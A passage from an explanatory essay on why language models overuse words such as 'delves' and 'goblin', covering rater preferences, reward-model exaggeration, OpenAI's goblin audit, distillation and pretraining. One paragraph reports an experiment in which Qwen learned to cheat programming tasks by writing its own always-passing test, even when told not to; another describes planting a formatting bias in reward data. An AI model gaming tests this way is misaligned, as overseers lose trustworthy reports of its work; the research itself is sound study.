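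The chi-square test also treats the ratings as independent, although each pair received about 135 of them and many came from the same person. The researchers fitted a second model that allows for this, and it put the average preference at 0.524. The reported *z* value of 33.2 measures the distance from zero, but an even split would be 0.5. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The experiment gives some reason to think that people preferred these 30 abstracts with the overused words, and weaker reason to think they would prefer such abstracts in general.

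Another difficulty is that the two abstracts in each pair were written separately, so although they matched in length and topic, they could differ in sentence structure, clarity or the details they included. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of such differences, but they acknowledge that they can't rule one out. A stricter test would compare abstracts that differ in only one word.

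The result for "nuanced" is the hardest to explain by raters' taste. The word had the largest increase between the base and instruct models, so raters' preference for it should be the clearest. But participants chose the word-laden version only 46.6% of the time in pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the others. With β at 0.1, the formula would reduce the odds of the "nuanced" versions to about a quarter of their original value and multiply those of the others by about six.

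Participants may have recognised "nuanced" as a sign of AI writing, as Juzek and Ward suggest. But if dislike of a word can be explained as a later backlash, the theory that feedback caused its overuse is hard to test, because it fits whether participants like the word or not. Judging by the averages, only about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word, so the reversal may also reflect peculiarities of those few abstracts.

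The researchers had already removed every abstract containing any of the 21 words from 2024, because of the backlash against "delve". The second experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about "delve", "underscore" or "intricate". Together, the two studies make it plausible that raters prefer such vocabulary, but they don't show that raters like any particular word.

### "Rather than" in real preference data

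Zamaraeva and colleagues used a more direct method in 2026, examining choices that developers had already collected for training. In two open datasets with human raters, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, they checked which chosen and rejected answers contained "rather than". After they controlled for length, the phrase multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.37 in HelpSteer2 and 1.24 in HelpSteer3, compared with 1.10 in the 2025 experiment. In two datasets judged by versions of GPT-4, the figures were 0.99 and 1.09.

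These raters were doing the real task, and no researcher chose the vocabulary. But answers that contain "rather than" may also be more careful or draw more useful distinctions, and controlling for length doesn't remove such differences. To separate the phrase's effect from that of answer quality, the researchers took 424 sentences from papers and had four open reward models score each sentence with its "rather than" clause, without it, and with another clause of the same length in its place.

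All four reward models scored sentences higher with the clause than without it. Much of the gain came from the added length, since the substitute clause also raised the score, but the original clause scored higher than the substitute in 67–71% of cases, depending on the model. In sentences from 2019 papers, the difference was clear for only two of the four models. Each sentence had only one substitute, so the models may have been rewarding what the clause said more than its contrastive form.

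For three of the four models, the clause added more reward in sentences where it had annoyed the study's first reader than in sentences where it hadn't. The second reader's annoyance was not related to the reward in this way. A reward model can therefore give higher scores to wording that some readers dislike.

The study also shows that a measurable preference in the data doesn't guarantee visible overuse in the model. Tülu 3's preference data favoured "rather than" with odds of 1.09, which the formula would turn into a factor of about 2.4 with β at 0.1. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three versions of the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 write papers from 2026 titles and abstracts. The phrase appeared 0.44 times per thousand words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 times after preference learning and 0.21 times in the final model. Each version used it only about two dozen times across all its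 papers, so the counts can't exclude a modest rise.

### Why raters might like these words

One hypothesis is that raters prefer the overused words because those words are common in their own dialect. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that "delve" might come from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which contains samples of English from around the world, and found no sign that the 21 words they studied were especially common in any one variety.

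This is weak evidence about the rarest words. The sample for most varieties has about a million words, and "delves" appeared about once per five million words in PubMed in 2020. If Nigerian writers used it ten times as often, a sample that size would contain about two examples. The corpus is more informative about words like "emphasizing", which appeared about eight times per million words in PubMed.

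The two rating experiments don't settle the question, because neither included a comparison group from Britain or the United States. The Indian participants disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", and the mostly African participants in the second study never saw the word. A good test would show the same pairs to raters from several countries, preferably people who hadn't heard that "delve" was a sign of AI.

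Raters' age may also help explain the overuse. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words were becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward suggest that models may have picked up a generational change already under way and made it much faster. The participants in their two studies were about 30 on average. But rising use in scientific abstracts is weak evidence of who was responsible, and the researchers don't report whether their younger participants liked the words more than the older ones did. The age and dialect explanations could also overlap, since young people in one country may use a word that older people elsewhere rarely do.

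The third explanation is that raters with little time and an unfamiliar subject may take certain words as a sign that the writer is competent, even if they don't use or like those words themselves. It takes a moment to notice that an abstract "underscores" an "intricate" relationship, and much longer to judge whether the relationship exists. Juzek and Ward think this explanation is likely, and suspect that few of the answers being rated were scientific abstracts. But a preference formed on academic prose in general could carry over into scientific writing.

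Expert reviewers' behaviour fits this account, although their preference for complex vocabulary disappeared over time. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, examined 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. At first, papers with more complex vocabulary, excluding technical terms, tended to receive better scores, but the coefficient for this relationship fell from +0.142 to −0.015.

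The papers might have changed over those years, so Zheng tested this with 81,850 reviews of ICLR submissions from across the period, all written in early 2025 by one family of AI models with the same prompt. The AI reviewers' coefficient hardly changed, from +0.080 to +0.082. People seem to have stopped treating elaborate words as a sign of quality once language models made them easy to produce. However, the human reviewers were specialists assessing whole papers, so people can rely on vocabulary even without the hurry of paid rating work.

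If raters' tastes changed in the same way, a study run in 2025 would underestimate how much earlier raters liked the words. That would make participants' lack of enthusiasm for "nuanced" less surprising. The choice of rater would also matter now, because an AI judge that has learned people's earlier tastes can keep rewarding elaborate vocabulary after people have lost interest in it.

No one has tested these explanations against each other, and people's general liking for familiar text may contribute to all of them. The skimming account has the most support, but most of that evidence is about elaborate vocabulary in general. The account doesn't explain why models came to favour "delves" over other impressive verbs.

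### How reward models exaggerate a taste

The calculation with 52.4% assumes that the reward model reproduces raters' preferences exactly. If it exaggerates them, the effect grows faster than the exaggeration, because doubling the reward gap squares the factor that multiplies the odds. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.096 multiplies the odds by 2.6, and a gap twice as large multiplies them by 6.8.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such exaggeration in five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They began with 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This imbalance is small, and the answers with jargon may have been better in other respects.

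The researchers then tried to isolate each feature. To test jargon, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer with more technical vocabulary. For example, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". They then had GPT-4o rewrite that version back into plain language, so that both answers in the final pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the dataset scored it.

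When these features were isolated, people showed little preference for them, but the reward models favoured them. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in more than half of the pairs for jargon and in 39.4% of pairs across all five features. The average correlation between a feature and the human judgements was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the judgements of a strong reward model.

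Reward models learn whatever helps predict raters' choices. If good answers in the training data contain jargon slightly more often than bad ones, jargon becomes a useful clue, and it is easier to detect than good reasoning. The reward model can then give jargon too much weight, even in answers where it has nothing to do with quality. A word could become overused this way even if no rater ever preferred it.

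The comparison is limited because the judges in the experiment lived in Britain and the United States and had not produced the training data, so some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes. Jargon also differs from the words on Juzek and Ward's list, since "delves" is no more technical than "explores". But the experiment shows that a reward model's preferences can be stronger than people's, or even the opposite.

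### Planting a preference and removing one

An earlier experiment shows that a reward model can learn such a preference from few examples. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues took 71,600 pairs of answers and removed those containing bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting.

When two answers differed only in whether they used a list, the reward model chose the one with a list 51% of the time. After the researchers added about 500 pairs of list examples, or 0.7% of the data, it did so 77.5% of the time. Adding the same proportion of bold examples raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The reward model already favoured bold text slightly before it had seen any in its preference data, so deleting every example of a feature may not be enough to remove a preference for it.

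The researchers then used these reward models to train language models, which began to use more bold text and lists. The effect was larger when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training than when it learned from a fixed set of answers. After one round of writing new answers, with 20,000 requests, the model's tendency to use this formatting was about as strong as that of a model trained with DPO on a fixed set from 60,000 requests, and further rounds strengthened it.

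One possible reason, based on the formula, is that Zhang and colleagues updated the reference model after each round, so the penalty applied only to drift since the previous round and not to drift from the original model. If each round multiplied the odds of some wording by 2.6, three rounds would multiply them by almost 18, so a developer could keep the drift in each round small and still end up far from the original model.

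This experiment planted a formatting bias, which is easier to isolate than a preference for a word and changes the look of a whole answer. Its examples were also artificially clean, whereas real raters have many other reasons for choosing an answer besides liking a particular word. The experiment shows that a few biased comparisons can change a model, but not how often this happens with ordinary vocabulary.

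Bharadwaj and colleagues did roughly the reverse in 2025. They found pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and added the new pairs to the reward model's training data. In these pairs jargon, for instance, appeared only in the worse answer. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points over jargon and by 22.8 over vagueness, while its score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

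Results for other features got worse. Disagreement over list formatting rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models' preference for lists had been close to people's before the treatment and fell below it afterward. To treat an overused word, a developer would therefore need to know how much people like it, as well as which word to target.

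## How a rewarded word spreads through later training: OpenAI's goblins

A reward can make a word more common even in answers that the reward never scored. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced in April 2026 to a reward for one of the chatbot's optional personalities. The habit also appeared in conversations that didn't use that personality, and in a later model that never offered the personality.

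OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include both words in the check. "Goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's output than before the launch, and "gremlin" was 52% more common. OpenAI did not find the increases alarming at the time.

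By the following March, when GPT-5.4 was out, the habit was easy to notice. In a discussion thread from that month, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 quoted three uses of the word from four messages in one chat, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". In these examples, goblins are a metaphor for hidden complications.

### The Nerdy personality

Each personality in ChatGPT comes with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt for "Nerdy" described a playful and wise mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

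Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response without that personality ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78).

Users might explain some of this, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, using Codex, its coding agent, to compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. Users' interests can't explain that difference, because the task was the same.

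The mathematics of preference learning shows that even a small advantage in reward can multiply a word's frequency, but OpenAI did not publish how large the advantage was for "goblin". The reward was meant to favour playful answers, which are more likely to mention goblins, so it may not have responded to the word itself. OpenAI's post doesn't report the stricter test of replacing "goblin" with another word in the same answer and scoring it again, much as Zamaraeva and colleagues did with clauses containing "rather than".

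### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Even if goblin mentions rise by a similar proportion across personalities, they can remain concentrated in one. Suppose goblins appear in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of other answers before training. If both rates rise fivefold, to 10% and 0.1%, goblins are still a hundred times as common in Nerdy answers.

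A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after others. The formula for reward amplification doesn't predict this spread because it describes the best outcome for each prompt separately and leaves the probabilities unchanged where no reward applies.

Goblin mentions rose less evenly across personalities in ChatGPT use than in training. According to a chart in OpenAI's post, they rose by 3,881% under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, by 737% under Quirky and by 265% under Friendly. These figures suggest that the habit spread more to personalities that resemble Nerdy, but people use each personality for different things, and the two models differ in more than this one reward.

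In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how goblins spread in a controlled experiment with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first gave Qwen thousands of ordinary requests and instructed it to include a goblin in every answer. Its answer to a question about the time in Perth, for example, included the phrase "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then trained models to imitate these answers under a single system prompt and counted how often goblins appeared under that prompt and many others.

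After this training, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and 0.4% with other prompts, on average across three training prompts. When the researchers first trained the model on goblin answers with no system prompt, the same later training produced goblins in 72.8% of answers with the training prompt and 68.0% with others. The earlier round had produced 46.4% by itself, so the later round added almost 22 percentage points under prompts that it had not used, compared with at most 0.4 points in a model with no earlier goblin training.

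Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when no prompt asks for anything else, and that this persona influences its other personas. If so, the effects of training that changes the default should spread widely, while the effects of training under a prompt that produces a very different persona should mostly stay with that prompt. To test this, they measured, before training, how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state. Across goblins and three other habits, a habit tended to spread less when it was trained under a prompt that moved the activations further, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. When Llama was trained under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it learned to mention goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% of answers with other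 prompts.

One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Training under it left a gap of 61.9 percentage points between that prompt and the others, so the goblins stayed mostly under that prompt. This result may be closer to OpenAI's than it looks, although it seems to count against OpenAI's explanation. A rate of 63.8% is about 160 times a rate of 0.4%, a stronger concentration than the factor of 78 in ChatGPT. If the model almost never mentioned goblins before training, 0.4% could also be a large proportional rise. A habit that looks confined in a laboratory test can therefore be common enough for millions of users to notice.

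The goblin experiment used imitation, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming problems where Qwen could cheat by supplying its own test that always passed. After training with a prompt describing an expert programmer, Qwen cheated in 49.8% of answers with that prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt, and 53.6% with a prompt telling it not to cheat. Rewards given under one prompt can change behaviour under others, though a trick that works on every programming problem may spread more easily than a metaphor.

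### The loop through reused answers

A rewarded word can also spread when developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, as DeepSeek did with R1. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
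4. Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the word.

A model that learned perfectly from a random sample of its own answers would mention goblins as often as before. For the word to become more common, something has to favour the answers that mention it, and a filter for quality or style could do so. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, and a filter keeps 60% of those answers but only 40% of the rest. About 1.5% of the remaining answers then mention goblins, and after five rounds of filtering and training the figure is about 7%. A filter that favours playful answers could have this effect without selecting for goblins directly, because playful answers are more likely to mention them.

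Goblins could also spread if developers took answers written with the Nerdy prompt and trained the model on them without that prompt. The model would then learn to write that way by default. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, this kind of training caused the most spread. OpenAI doesn't say how it selected the training answers or which prompts accompanied them.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. When OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing the two words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, so it learned from these examples. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

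It is hard to say how much of the increase came from those examples. GPT-5.5's training may also have included the Nerdy reward, since OpenAI says only that the model never launched with that personality. To measure the effect of reused answers, OpenAI would have to train a version of the model without the creature examples and keep everything else the same.

### What each remedy changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring it removed the prompt under which most of the mentions appeared but did not change the model's weights. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds.

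For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. It made both changes because old answers could keep teaching the model the word after the reward was gone, and the reward could keep encouraging new goblin answers even if the old ones were filtered out. But such a filter can also discard good answers about real pigeons, and it can't remove a tic that nobody has thought to search for.

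These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed it mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the prompt never to mention such creatures unless clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* (2026) reports that the instruction appeared twice. The instruction affects the model only while it is in the prompt, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the creatures back.

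An informal test suggests that the Codex prompt can change whether a model calls goblins good or bad, as well as how often it mentions them. In *goblin mode 24 hours later* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the author asked GPT-5.5 ten times whether goblins were good or bad. The model answered "bad" every time without a system prompt and "good" every time with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 answered "good" twice without the prompt and ten times with it. The ban on goblins may not have caused the change, because the prompt contains many other instructions.

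Jeremy Laird of *PC Gamer* called the instruction a band-aid and doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. He was right about GPT-5.5, because the instruction didn't change the model's weights. The criticism applies less to later models, because OpenAI also changed the reward and the data. A more serious objection is that OpenAI found the cause only after the habit had grown over several releases. It began looking because the word was so conspicuous, and it might not have noticed a reward that favoured "notably" to the same degree.

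OpenAI concludes that the goblins are a powerful example of how rewards can shape behaviour in unexpected ways. It says the investigation produced new tools for auditing models and fixing the causes of problems. A good test of those tools would be whether they can find an overused word before users complain about it.

The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* (2026) argues that the goblins are the cleanest evidence so far for the mechanism behind philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues the goal of making paperclips by destructive means. In that mechanism, a system settles on an unintended shortcut to its goal. Whether the goblins count as misalignment is a separate question. The comparison works best if mentioning a goblin earned a higher reward by itself, but OpenAI's audit did not isolate the word from the playful style around it.

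### What the audit leaves unproved

The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Its evidence is the concentration of goblins under Nerdy, the higher scores for answers that mentioned them, and the rise in both kinds of answer during training. This makes it likely that the reward increased the habit, but doesn't show how much of the increase it caused.

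The Nerdy prompt would probably have led to some mentions of goblins without any reward, because it asked for playful language and said that the strangeness of the world should be "acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". This helps explain why Nerdy answers mentioned goblins more often than other answers did, but not why the rate under the same prompt rose during training.

The reward also may not explain why the model first mentioned goblins. Gizmodo reported in April 2026 that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would be months before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before its first measurements. Reinforcement learning has little opportunity to reward a word that the model never writes, so something else must have led the model to start using it.

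Pretraining text is an obvious possible source of the creature metaphors. One user in the thread started by pants2 pointed out that engineers have long talked about gremlins in machines, and suggested that models favour such metaphors because they explain hidden complexity in a single word. A commenter on LessWrong quoted an early Unix manual that describes a gnome collecting the characters a user types. These examples could help explain why a model would use creature metaphors at all, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next.

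If the earlier mentions of goblins were already part of ChatGPT's default behaviour, they might also explain why the reward's effects spread. ChatGPT would then have resembled the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on goblins before introducing a specific prompt. This is speculative, because OpenAI hasn't published how often the model mentioned goblins before the Nerdy training began.

Simple tests from outside the company mostly failed to reproduce the habit. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, the LessWrong post's author asked five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the five models mentioned goblins in only two of 50 answers. The author took these results as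 evidence that human feedback was not the cause, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes trigger the habit.

The results fit OpenAI's explanation better than the author thought. A one-word answer can't contain a metaphor about legal complications, and none of the tests used the Nerdy prompt. With ten answers per model, the tests would also usually miss a habit that appeared in 1% of answers. A word can be common in one kind of answer and almost absent from another, so a model's choice of favourite word is weak evidence of which words it uses in metaphors.

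### Wording inherited from other models

Reused answers can also carry a habit from one company's models to another's, since training recipes such as Tülu 3's include other models' answers. Researchers call training on another model's answers distillation. They call the model that wrote the answers the teacher and the new model the student.

Some teacher models repeat the same wording across many answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports counts from several models' answers to mathematics problems, with 200 answers per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers. Llama 3.3 70B put numbered step headings in every answer, averaging about seven per answer.

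It is less certain that students keep their teachers' exact words. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student's teacher from its summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. Shared sequences of words did not reliably identify the teacher, but students did imitate their teachers' sequences of parts of speech. For example, "delves into the intricate" and "looks at the complex" are both a verb followed by a preposition, an article and an adjective. A student can therefore copy its teacher's sentence structure without copying the verbs its teacher overuses.

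These sentence patterns can survive a good deal of later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve public models descended from two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Ten of the twelve had gone through further training with rewards or self-play, without new answers from R1. The paper compared sequences of three to five parts of speech in each model's answers with those in the answers of several possible teachers. This method identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve models, on both mathematics and conversation, but not for the two original models before distillation.

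Jang and colleagues also tracked models through training and found that the teacher's patterns appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when models learn from examples, and persisted through preference learning and reinforcement learning. But the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech, so their results can't show whether a particular word would last as long.

Students can also show a habit more often than their teachers. *Asking Back* (2026) describes planting a conversational habit in a teacher's answers as a hidden watermark that would reveal whether someone had trained a model on them. In one condition, the teacher showed the habit in 17.85% of its answers. Students based on Gemma and Qwen showed it in 15.5% and 16.0% of theirs, but a third student showed it in about 32%, or 179% of the teacher's rate.

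The difference would compound over several generations of models. If each student kept 88% of its teacher's rate, about two-thirds of the original rate would remain after three generations. If each reached 179% of its teacher's rate, the habit would become almost six times as common, provided the rate could still rise that far. The 179% figure comes from a single small student, so it shows that imitation can amplify a habit but not that it usually does.

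Developers can keep some of these phrases out of the training examples. According to earlier work cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, a highly customised prompt template can suppress a teacher's stylistic habits while developers collect its answers. This leaves the teacher's weights unchanged but gives the student fewer examples of the habit to imitate.

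## What pretraining text contributes

A base model learns its wording from its pretraining text, so the simplest explanation for overuse is that the favoured words were already common there. Whether this explains the overuse of "delves" depends on which part of that text we look at, because a word can be rare overall but common in one kind of text.

### Overall frequency and register

In linguistics, a register is the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as a scientific abstract or a football report. Suppose a model's training text has a billion words, ten million of them from blurbs for podcasts, exhibitions and university courses. Suppose also that "delves" appears 180 times per million words in the blurbs ("this episode delves into the history of salt") and 0.5 times per million everywhere else. That makes 1,800 uses in the blurbs and 495 in the rest, or about 2.3 per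 million words overall.

A base model predicts each word from the text before it, so how often it uses "delves" depends on the kind of text it is continuing. It would use the word about 180 times per million words when continuing a blurb and 0.5 times per million when continuing most other text. Comparing its blurbs with the whole training text would make it seem to overuse "delves" almost eightyfold, even though it was imitating blurbs accurately.

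The model may also sometimes write in the wrong register, because a typed request for an abstract looks different from the start of a journal article. Suppose it wrote one abstract in ten in the style of a blurb and the rest like real abstracts, where "delves" appears perhaps 0.3 times per million words. It would then use the word about 18 times per million on average, sixty times the rate in real abstracts, even without any reward for using it.

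### The 21 words in abstracts, news and Wikipedia

In 2024, Juzek and Ward searched stand-ins for training data. Their results show how much a register would have to contribute. The table gives uses per million words for six of the 21 words they studied.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | arXiv abstracts | Mostly news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
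| underscores | 60.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| realm | 10.7 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 1.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

"Delves" appeared 57 times as often in ChatGPT's output as in arXiv abstracts. The true gap may be larger, because the arXiv figure averages all years up to August 2024, including abstracts that ChatGPT helped write.

Four of the 21 words are exceptions. "Boasts" is more common in news than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "surpasses", "surpassing" and "realm" are more common on arXiv. They are on the list because ChatGPT uses them more than biomedical authors do. Ordinary imitation could explain these four if ChatGPT brought habits from other kinds of writing into biomedicine. "Surpasses", for instance, suits computer science papers that report beating an earlier method.

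Imitation of pretraining text could explain the overuse of "delves" only if some register used the word dozens of times as often as arXiv does, and if a request for a scientific abstract led the model to imitate that register instead of real abstracts. The search makes this unlikely but can't rule it out, because the real training mix is unknown and the search didn't separate the registers within each collection.

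Results from a newer model are further evidence against simple imitation. When Juzek and Ward gave the same summaries to GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. The web's use of "underscore" is unlikely to have changed seventy-five-fold between the two models. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have reacted to the overuse, but warn that their method could have produced some of the difference.

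Comparing registers separately requires human and model text of many kinds. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) built such a collection in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*. They took 500 English texts from a corpus that covers many genres and predates ChatGPT, gave models the first 500 words of each, and asked for a continuation. The human originals total only about a million words, which is enough to study common words but too few for rare ones like "delves", which would appear perhaps once or twice.

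### What base models overuse

If pretraining were the main source of the preferences, base models should already show them. Juzek and colleagues ranked the words that base models from six families overuse when continuing PubMed abstracts. "Result" ranks first among content words, appearing in about 13 more windows per hundred than in human text. "Suggest" appears in almost ten more and "significantly" in about five more. "Show" and "conclusion" are also in the top twenty.

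These words are standard at the end of an abstract, as in "These results suggest that". The researchers think that models amplify wording that was already typical of scientific writing. Part of the excess may come from decoding, because the models always chose the most likely word, which favours common ones. None of the 21 words from 2024 is in the base models' top twenty, but this measure would miss a word as rare as "delves".

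Post-training seems to replace some of these stock words with others. "Result" scores 0.132 for base models but is missing from the instruct models' top twenty content words, where the lowest score is 0.044. "Finding", "furthermore" and "additionally" are on the instruct models' list but not the base models' list. For example, a base model's "In addition, these results show" might become "Furthermore, these findings highlight". Pretraining can explain why a model ends an abstract with a stock phrase, but these changes suggest that later training influences which phrase it uses.

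Recent base models, however, are no longer trained only on human writing. According to Milička and colleagues, the training text of Llama 3.1, one of the six families, runs to December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. A base model trained on abstracts written with ChatGPT will learn their higher rate of "delves". When it is compared with its instruct version, the word will then seem to come from pretraining, even if raters' feedback to an older model started the rise.

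OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, avoids this problem because its training text ends in June 2021 and so contains nothing written by ChatGPT. OpenAI discontinued the model in early 2025, but Milička and colleagues had saved its continuations of their texts, so researchers can still check whether a common habit appears in them.

### When raters prefer familiar text

Pretraining and feedback can also act together. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters favour text that seems familiar, which it calls typicality bias. It cites psychological research showing that people like things they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. The paper measures how typical an answer is by the probability a base model assigns to it.

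They write the reward for an answer as

*r* = *r*<sub>true</sub> + α ln *p*<sub>0</sub>

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is how useful the answer really is, *p*<sub>0</sub> is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a term for noise, which cancels out.

At the best balance between reward and drift, as the mathematics of preference learning showed, an answer's probability is *p*<sub>0</sub> × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*. The new term adds a factor of exp((α/β) ln *p*<sub>0</sub>), which is *p*<sub>0</sub> raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the *p*<sub>0</sub> already in the formula gives

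*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub><sup>1 + α/β</sup> × exp(*r*<sub>true</sub>/β) / *Z*

Suppose two answers are equally useful, but the base model is twice as likely to produce the first as the second. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and training makes the first answer four times as likely as the second. If α is twice β, the first becomes eight times as likely. This happens even when the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly.

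Typicality bias amplifies the base model's existing preferences. If a base model opens an abstract with "explores" forty times as often as with "delves", an exponent of 2 raises the ratio to 1,600 to 1, and "delves" almost disappears. The bias can make "delves" more common only where the base model already prefers it, as it might in a blurb. If the ratio of "delves" to "explores" there were 3 to 2, the same exponent would raise it to 9 to 4. Typicality bias therefore explains the overuse of stock words like "suggest" better than the overuse of rare ones.

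It also doesn't explain participants' choices in Juzek and Ward's second rating experiment. The researchers selected the abstracts for words that the instruct model used more than the base model did, so the words were less typical of the base model. If participants did like those words, it was for some other reason.

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and their co-authors used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1's largest base model and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5's base model, each with a margin of 0.07. When one answer's lead in predictability grew by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher rating rose by a factor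 of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model.

When two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may still be clearer or better organised, and a rater may prefer it for that reason rather than for its familiarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that improbable text is often defective and that quality falls when text is either very probable or very improbable, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable dislike of bad writing.

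The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula, because the researchers calculated α from each answer's average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the whole-answer figure is 200 times the average. With β at 0.1, using 0.57 directly gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn odds of 40 to 1 into tens of billions to 1. Dividing α by 200 first gives an exponent of about 1.03, and odds of 40 to 1 become only about 44 to 1. HelpSteer is therefore evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show that the bias has a large effect on the wording of a long answer. The effect could be much stronger in very short answers, such as a single word.

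A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* covered four preference datasets and five base models, which gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The test did not control for correctness, and a good base model should give correct answers somewhat higher probability. One of the datasets contains GPT-4's judgements, so AI judges may share the bias. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging.

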